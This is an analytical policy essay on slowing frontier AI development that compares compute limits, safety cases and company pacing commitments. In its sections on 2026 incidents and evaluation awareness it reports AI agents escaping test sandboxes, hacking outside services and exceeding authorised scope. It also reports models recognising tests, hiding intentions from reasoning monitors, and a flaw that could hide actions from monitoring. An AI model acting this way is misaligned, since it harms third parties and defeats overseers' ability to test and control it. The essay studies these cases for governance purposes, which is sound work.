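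### Four tests for rules about AI

For AI, four questions help to separate the two kinds of rule:

- Does the rule remove an option, or govern how the developer uses it?
- Can an outsider observe whether the developer complies?
- Does the rule work if the developer is careless or dishonest?
- Does anyone have to judge whether a system is safe in order to apply the rule?

A purely structural control removes an option, lets outsiders see whether the developer complies, works on any developer, and can be applied without judging safety. A purely behavioural requirement is the opposite on all four points. Most proposals fall in between.

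A rule can remove an option and still be hard to observe. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The blogger still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the threat of legal action by investors is a poor substitute for an auditor who can inspect the data centre.

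Carelessness and dishonesty also need different remedies. A cap on compute works on a careless developer because complying takes no skill at safety, but a dishonest developer can still break it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two ways to cheat on almost any pacing rule: misleading auditors about what the visible chips are doing, or doing the forbidden work on hidden chips.

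Any sensible limit, structural or not, depends on a judgement about how dangerous AI is. A government that sets a cap makes that judgement in advance for every developer, while an assessor reviewing safety cases has to make a new one for each system. The table applies the four questions to seven rules.

| Rule | Removes an option? | Can an outsider observe compliance? | Works on a careless or dishonest developer? | Needs a judgement about safety? | Kind |
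|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold that only triggers testing | No. A developer above it may carry on once it has tested. | Partly. Auditors can count compute, but the quality of the tests is harder to see. | Poorly. A careless developer can run weak tests and a dishonest one can hide results. | Not for the trigger, but yes for the tests. | Behavioural |
| Cap on compute | Yes. The developer may not use more. | Yes, if auditors can account for all the chips. | Yes if it is careless. A dishonest developer may hide chips. | Only to set the level. | Structural |
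| Waiting period before using a new model | Yes, for a time. | For public release, yes. For internal use, only with access to the company. | Yes if it is careless. A dishonest developer may start early in secret. | Only to set the length, unless safety work is exempt. | Mostly structural |
| Safety case that a regulator must accept | Yes, until the regulator accepts it. | Partly. The document is easy to see, but the facts behind it aren't. | Partly. The regulator can reject poor work but may miss concealed evidence. | Yes, for every system. | Mixed |
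| Embedded evaluators | No, unless they can stop the work. | Yes. Outsiders can confirm that they are there and have access. | Partly. They make concealment harder but can't make a developer competent. | It depends on what they check. | A way to check either kind |
| Liability for harm | No. | Usually only after harm occurs. | Poorly for catastrophes, since a company can't pay more than it owns. | Under negligence, a court judges the developer's care afterwards. Under strict liability, it needn't. | Mostly behavioural |
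| Tax on compute for capabilities research | No, but it makes the option dearer. | Yes, under the same conditions as a cap. | Partly. A careless developer still pays, but a rich one may pay and carry on. | Only to set the rate. | Mixed |

A compute threshold can trigger behavioural requirements without capping training, though it is easy to mistake for a structural control because it is a number of floating-point operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that regulators can measure training compute before training starts, but that it is a coarse guide to capability and becomes a worse one as algorithms become more efficient. A government can accept a less accurate number for a trigger than for a cap, because a developer that crosses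 a trigger by accident only has to do more tests and paperwork, whereas under a cap it would have to stop.

Exemptions can turn a structural control into a partly behavioural one. Amodei's proposed legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use powerful new models to build more advanced successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities research. Using a model to help design a better way of training models to follow instructions could plausibly count as either. Without the exemptions, the rule would be much easier to check, but it would also delay the research that the extra time is supposed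 to allow.

Enforceable requirements to adopt safeguards also contain structural controls. Lifland gives the example of a rule that bars developers from training models above a certain size until they have adopted certain safeguards. To enforce it, a regulator has to make sure that no data centre runs such training in the meantime. He finds that every proposal his group has seriously considered needs some limit on inputs as a fallback. The leverage limit is a similar fallback in bank regulation for when banks' risk weights are wrong.

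OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed a mixture of structural controls and behavioural requirements. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants companies to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would apply to every company, whatever its safety record, but deciding whether companies have reached the milestone would require a judgement about safety. Pachocki hasn't specified where the initial limit should be.

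Embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They don't fit either kind very well because they can check a cap on compute as easily as a testing requirement. A government that wants them therefore still has to decide what they should enforce. Amodei lists them among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Risk assessments and testing are behavioural, and the speed limits are structural.

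Liability is behavioural when courts ask whether a developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so the law prescribes no conduct and works more like a tax paid only after an accident. With a tax on capabilities compute, the government collects the money before anything goes wrong, when the company still has it, but a careful company pays as much as a careless one.

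### A careful firm and a careless firm

Structural controls are generally easier to observe than behavioural requirements, which regulators can enforce only by relying on information that the developer holds. However, behavioural requirements address risk more directly.

Suppose two firms each use 100 units of compute a year for capabilities research. The careful firm isolates its test systems and monitors its models closely, and each unit adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The careless firm does little of this, and each unit adds 0.1 points. The government can cap each firm at 40 units or require safeguards that would limit the added risk to 0.02 points per unit.

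| Rule | Careful firm's risk | Careless firm's risk | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Cap at 40 units | 0.4% | 4% | 4.4% |
| Safeguards, and the careless firm complies | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Safeguards, and the careless firm complies only on paper | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Cap and safeguards, and the careless firm complies | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Cap and safeguards, and the careless firm adopts the safeguards only on paper | 0.4% | 4% | 4.4% |

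The cap makes each firm give up 60 units of research, which removes 6 points of risk at the careless firm but only 0.6 at the careful one. Under the safeguard requirement, the careful firm gives up nothing, because it already has the safeguards. But the careless firm, which the government most needs to change, is also the most likely to comply only on paper.

If the safeguard requirement works on the careless firm with probability *p*, the expected total risk is (11 − 8*p*)%, which is lower than the cap's 4.4% only if *p* is above 82.5%. A government that can't be that sure of its inspectors should prefer the cap in this example, and should prefer having both to having either alone if it thinks the further reduction in risk is worth the lost research.

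However, the example favours the cap because it assumes that risk falls in proportion to compute. Progress falls less than compute does, as ChinaTalk pointed out, and risk may too. If the cap reduced each firm's risk by only 30%, the total would be 7.7%, and the safeguards would do better if they worked more than about 41% of the time. A dishonest firm might also hide chips, and the cap would then fail for much the same reason as the safeguards.

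The example treats each firm's level of care as fixed, but rules can change it. The AI Futures Project compares requirements on how companies divide their compute with a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. Under the maximum, companies would have a reason to adopt safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower their assessed risk. Under a limit on compute, switching to such an algorithm would slow a company even further without any regulatory benefit.

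A limit on compute may also slow developers at the wrong time. If companies can spend only a constant share of their compute on capabilities research, most of the time gained comes while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project thinks time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research. Going slower also helps only a little if a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The company needs to withdraw the model, and a risk maximum gives it a reason to do so.

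The AI Futures Project considers a well-run system of risk assessment the ideal, but would start with simpler limits because a badly run system could be worse than a crude rule. Companies will press the assessors to find their models safe. A government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a compute limit applies to every frontier company equally. Officials could take bribes under either system, but it's easier to prove that a company used more compute than allowed than to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

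Weitzman also notes that if an executive agency can change a pollution charge but only the legislature can change a pollution limit, the charge is more flexible but also more vulnerable to special interests. He adds that ease of checking can by itself decide which kind of rule to use. Nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground around an open-pit mine, but an inspector can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an AI regulator can count chips much more easily than it can estimate the chance that a model will escape control.

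### Classifying the pacing proposals

People who propose ways to slow AI don't usually sort them into structural and behavioural. The AI Futures Project classifies them by five features.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Target: what the proposal acts on | Measured capabilities; the division of compute; the supply of compute; assessed risk; the use of AI in AI research; human researchers; public releases; incentives to do research, for example by making companies publish it |
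| Incentive: how it changes the target | A minimum or maximum percentage; an absolute minimum or maximum; a tax or subsidy; a hard line |
| Authority: who imposes it | A national government; the companies themselves; an international agreement |
| Auditor: who checks it | Independent third parties; a government agency; representatives of other companies; the public; whistleblowers; AI systems, alone or assisting people |
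| Access: what the auditor can see | Public information; answers to set questions or benchmark results; company systems, as an employee would see them; the company from inside, as an embedded auditor; the use of compute directly, for example through devices that monitor network traffic |

Amodei's waiting period, for instance, targets the use of AI in AI research, and its incentive is a minimum number of days. Congress would be the authority. Embedded evaluators, with almost as much access as an employee, could be the auditors.

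The target and incentive largely determine whether a proposal is structural or behavioural. A maximum on compute is structural, while a maximum on assessed risk is mixed because it involves a judgement about safety. The auditor and their access determine whether anyone can observe compliance, so the same rule can score well or badly on that test. For example, a 60-day wait is easier to verify with an evaluator on site than when only the company can see it.

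Lifland asks instead whether a proposal is conditional. An unconditional rule holds every company to the same limit at all times, such as a 10% cap on compute for AI research throughout a period of rapid progress. A conditional rule makes a company slow down only if, for example, a risk assessment goes badly, so one company may have to slow down while another doesn't. In between, a government might adjust a limit from time to time without saying in advance what would lead it to do so. Conditional rules prevent less progress unnecessarily, but the condition is often a judgement about safety, and the developer has private information relevant to that judgement.

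Some proposals start with one kind of rule and move to the other. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies first disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor verifying the figures. This is a behavioural requirement and does not slow anyone down. The companies would then shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers, safety research and other non-capabilities work, which is a structural control if there is a binding cap. A government would find it hard to enforce such a cap without the disclosures.

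Leicht distinguishes three types of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates are standards that developers must meet before going further. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Input limits are the most clearly structural. Leicht says they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, though he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. Safety gates, like safety cases, are partly structural and partly behavioural. Speed limits don't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe, but unlike a limit on chips, they require a trustworthy measure of progress.

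Leicht thinks sustainable pacing would combine all three in sequence. He also expects politicians to act whether or not anyone has worked out how to do this. If nobody offers them a better method when they become alarmed, he predicts they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or two, banning new models, or moving all compute to serving customers.

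## How behavioural requirements on developers have worked

Almost every rule that applies to frontier developers today is behavioural. These rules include duties to disclose, which require a developer to publish or report something; duties to assess, which require it to test its models or let someone else examine them; and duties to refrain, which bar it from training, using or releasing a model while some condition holds. Disclosure and assessment slow a developer only by the time they take, and legislators have imposed very few duties to refrain.

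### What developers must do today

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate their general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate the risks. Companies must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to mitigate could in principle force a company to hold a model back, but the Act doesn't set a level of risk at which it must.

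The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment restricts development as well as release, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

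California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Amodei has defended the revenue condition as a way to spare smaller companies that are unlikely to build frontier models, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that it frees them from extra burdens.

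SB 53 has no general rule about when developers must stop. If a developer's framework includes a promise to pause, the state can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking it. That gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

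New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act close to SB 53, although developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

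The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Under the accord, a company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check these controls, and a board committee receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

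Most duties to refrain have come from the companies' own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company lists dangerous abilities, sets capability thresholds for them, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, called Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person's help.

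| Rule | Legal force in December 2026 | Disclose | Assess | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Report serious incidents | Evaluate models and assess systemic risks | No fixed trigger |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Give the Commission a safety framework and model reports | As in the Act, in more detail | Stop if the company itself judges the risk unacceptable |
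| SB 53 | Binding, with fines | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | Assess catastrophic risks as the framework describes | Only what the developer puts in its framework |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Close to SB 53 | No ban on unreasonably risky releases, unlike the 2025 bill |
| White House accord | None | Report to a board committee | Internal checks and an outside auditor | None |
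| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Voluntary | Publish risk reports and safety plans | Assess risks | Delay only with a significant lead over rivals |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | Publish test results | Test for dangerous abilities | Hold a model back until safeguards suffice, with an exception if a rival doesn't |

### Company commitments under competition

Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused alone, others would move ahead with weaker protections and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions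 to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic kept its promise to delay only for when it is far ahead, which is when a delay harms a company least. It dropped the promise for close races, where companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Amodei himself says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the remaining promise may seldom apply.

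Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, however, because a pause by a careful company could raise the total risk if its customers and researchers left for a careless one. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still reduces the risk, but the companies are equally careful to begin with, so the model doesn't cover this case. A pledge that a company would break under pressure is also worse than no pledge if governments rely on it.

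OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Rodriguez (2026), in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, treats the clause as evidence that competitive pressure has entered the companies' own rules. The conditions are stricter than her summary suggests, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. The clause doesn't appear in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) or *Path to Astra* (2026), in which the company explains why it slowed down that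 summer.

Clauses like these make each company's standards depend partly on what its competitors do. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its requirements, and Anthropic has less reason to delay if the same release has erased its lead. The least careful developer can therefore lower the other companies' standards without any company breaking its own rules. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a coordinated and verifiable way for frontier developers to slow down or pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A shared rule of that kind would remove the reason for the escape clauses, at least among the companies it covered.

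Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei says he has told new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. In September, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But copying a rival's evaluators is easier than copying its delay, and both companies had by then weakened their promises to hold back.

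### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, some agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

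Later that month Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they reposted already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

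The damage was limited, but these incidents matter here because they happened at two companies with detailed safety frameworks and large safety teams. OpenAI already monitored its agents, but it concentrated on internal deployment and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It didn't apply the same monitoring to every test in which a model could use tools. Its commercial products had stronger safeguards than the models it was testing, and OpenAI later found in retrospective tests that those safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

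SB 53 leaves a similar gap. In a newsletter, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their security throughout development.

Another incident, on 20 September, exposed the weakness of a safety case. OpenAI was training an agent to find information in a stored copy of the web, and the agent reached the live internet through a gap in the restrictions. The company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). A safety case makes such assumptions explicit so that an assessor can challenge them, but a regulator reading this one before the incident would have had to find a flaw that OpenAI had missed in its own system.

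### Tests that models can recognise

A model shows evaluation awareness when it can tell that researchers are testing it. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test overstates how well it behaves. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests about half the time. Astra wrote a much shorter chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) when researchers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it in September 2026.

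OpenAI's own results look far better. The company built honeypot tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is evidence of good alignment only to the extent that Astra couldn't tell what the tests were for, because a badly aligned model that recognised the honeypots would get the same result.

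Tests are more likely to miss harmful behaviour if a model can recognise them and behave well in response. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks. If it behaves the same way under test, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing the problem. That chance rises to 61% if the model recognises half the tests and behaves well in those, and to about 90% if it recognises 90% of them.

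If a model recognises tests at random, running more of them can compensate. About 3,000 tests without misbehaviour give 95% confidence that the true rate of misbehaviour is below one in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them, and about 6,000 are enough if it recognises half. But recognition probably isn't random, because the unusually tempting situations that test a model best are also the most likely to look like tests. A model that recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise misbehave will pass them all, however many are run.

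Monitoring a model's reasoning is a partial remedy, but The Straits Times notes that OpenAI's 2025 research found that a model with information about the monitoring can learn to hide its intentions. Using the model under close watch can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff used a model built for long tasks, they found new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new tests. But the model was already in use inside the company by then, so evidence from internal use comes too late for a rule meant to govern internal deployment.

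### When companies slowed themselves down

The companies did slow down in 2026, which is the best evidence that behavioural requirements can work. The table lists the main cases.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
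| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Other training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until 1 October | Work with less capable models |
| OpenAI, from late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No announced end | Frontier training, from 1 October |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Releases of other models |

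OpenAI attributed the August slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety and alignment, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research". Some work resumed under stricter controls while other work waited.

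OpenAI said the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company gave no total, but it estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. It also adopted a small duty to refrain. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule doesn't require proof of danger, so it is stricter than most of what legislators have passed.

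OpenAI stopped the affected training run after the agent reached the internet in September, and later extended the pause to its most capable models generally. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The company then used teams of agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's count of 11 days, which appears to run from the incident, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

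OpenAI abandoned the model that had reached the internet, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release, and it shows that tests still catch some problems despite evaluation awareness. As with any delayed release, the delay probably slowed OpenAI's research much less than its sales.

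Anthropic was less consistent in the summer. In mid-August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

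Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining is different because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the weights of its next model from theft and to improve its alignment work, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

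Other figures make the delay look smaller. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, by METR's recent estimate, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, the company would still have advanced about 1.8 times as far over a year as it did at the old speed. The delay affected only pretraining, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though funds tracking an index had to buy the shares that day because the index was adding the company.

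The same blogger mentions that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, a delay that may have set the company back more. Amodei later wrote that it had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic made one of its largest sacrifices just as it was withdrawing its promise to pause. The written commitments of 2026 were a poor guide to what the companies did, which was sometimes more than they had promised and sometimes less.

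### What stricter enforcement would change

Every company in these cases decided for itself when to slow down and when it was safe to resume. OpenAI did invite outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal systems. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes and had no power to keep training paused until they did. A law could give a regulator that power, so this is a weakness of voluntary rules rather than of behavioural rules in general.

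Anthropic could weaken its promises because it wrote the policy that contained them, but it can't amend a statute. Binding rules can still be weakened, as New York's law was before it took effect. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Some of the changes are overdue because the old document didn't account for how dangerous models could become during training, and a statute with the same gap would have taken longer to fix.

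Stricter enforcement would not have prevented some other failures. OpenAI didn't know about the gap in its network restrictions before 20 September, so it wasn't hiding it. Larger fines might have made it search harder, and a skilled inspector might have found the gap, but a legal duty to assess risk doesn't give a developer the knowledge it lacks. A binding law also wouldn't make tests harder for models to recognise.

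In the earlier example of a careful firm and a careless one, the choice between safeguards and a cap on compute depended on how likely the safeguards were to work, and the danger was that a firm would comply only on paper. The 2026 failures happened at companies that were apparently trying to comply, so even a regulator that eliminated cheating couldn't count on every safeguard working. Evaluation awareness makes this worse, because the regulator may not be able to tell whether a safeguard worked.

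Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. Thezvi also doubts that legislators could write a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't game if they chose to, and he has the same doubt about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

All this is weak evidence about strict behavioural rules, because nobody has tried them on frontier AI for long. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and the RAISE Act hadn't taken effect. Strict rules might work much better than voluntary ones, especially if inspectors can enter a company and stop its work.

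Even then, a behavioural rule would slow development only until the company satisfied it. OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days because OpenAI had fixed the problems it found. That is how the rule should work if the aim is to make each model safe. It does much less to give hospitals, power companies and governments time to prepare, because they may need many months however quickly the developer fixes its own systems.

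## Limits on computing power

A limit on compute slows even a developer that has met every safety requirement, because training, experiments and AI labour all need chips. How much depends on which compute the law limits and whether the limit is a fixed amount or a share.

### Why compute is a candidate for control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons to govern AI through compute. Compute is detectable, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning a government can deny someone chips, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can pass it on. It is quantifiable, so companies can report how much they use and inspectors can check the reports. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the supply chain, including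 chip design, manufacturing and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests measuring compute by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. It also calls compute contested, since some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

Chips are fairly easy to count, but a count doesn't show how dangerous the work on them is. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware weaken compute controls over time, that some narrow models are dangerous despite needing little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. Counting is also less useful when a rule depends on what the chips are doing, because the same chips can switch between training a model and running one for customers.

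### Four kinds of limit

| Rule | Example | What a developer at the limit must do | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that triggers duties | The EU's 10²⁵ operations | Test, report and take precautions | Training of any size, once the developer meets the duties |
| Cap on one training run | No run above 10²⁶ operations | Stop the run | Experiments, data generation and smaller runs |
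| Cap on total stock or supply | A quota on chip production | Manage with the chips it has | How it uses those chips |
| Allocation rule | At most 15% of compute for capabilities research | Move chips to other work | The total, which can keep growing |

A compute threshold is the mildest of these limits and the only one that governments have widely adopted for frontier training. It can matter even where no statute sets one because, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk under existing law.

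A cap on the size of single training runs is meant to restrict the step at which a company turns its research into a much stronger model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt all training above a set size. It proposes building the limit into the chips, for example through hardware that stops after a certain number of operations or works only in a fixed cluster. The paper acknowledges that some of this hardware isn't ready.

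However, most research compute doesn't go into the final training run. The blogger felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the final run uses about 10% of a company's research and development compute. That figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year. If it is roughly right, a cap on training runs leaves the other 90% free for experiments that make the permitted runs more effective. The cap would still block some of those improvements, because certain methods work only at large scale. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would have achieved little.

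Suppose a law fixes the cap at 10²⁶ operations and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run at the cap would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep the permitted capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, barely above the EU's threshold for extra duties. The LessWrong forum post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* gives a tenfold efficiency gain per year as a rough current rate. At that rate, a run at the original cap would, after two years, achieve what takes 10²⁸ operations today.

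The fixed cap still slows development. If the largest runs would otherwise have tripled in size each year, a run without the cap would achieve 81 times as much after two years, compared with nine times as much under the cap. Because each step in capability requires multiplying the amount of compute, progress under the cap would be half as fast. But capability can still grow under a fixed cap, and the cap becomes harder to enforce as smaller companies and poorer states learn to achieve more with less compute.

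Al Ramiah and colleagues would revise the limit whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less compute. The European Commission can already update its threshold without a new act of parliament. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which don't go out of date when models need less compute. But regulators can't measure capability until after the training run.

A cap on the total stock or supply of chips is the bluntest option. A government could limit chip production or forbid new data centres, and inspectors would need to know very little about what happens inside the data centres. But felipecalerof points out that a moratorium on data centres would affect customers as much as research. It would also restrict weaker AI that poses little danger, and scientific systems such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold. A moratorium also doesn't limit the use of chips already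 installed, so a company could respond by shifting them from customers to researchers.

### Dividing a company's compute

An allocation rule lets a company own as many chips as it likes but restricts how it uses them. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that each frontier company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, which would leave no more than 5% for capabilities research. The company would still earn money from most of its chips.

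Transparency matters because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much research is both. The AI Futures Project would spare regulators that judgment by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company could still use that compute to improve its models' abilities, but it would pay the whole cost while every rival shared the benefit. Companies could instead donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

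Safety researchers learn most from experiments on a company's production system, but publishing those experiments could reveal details the company wants to keep secret. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that shows a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start the safety minimum at about 5% of compute, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it towards 25% once the arrangement worked.

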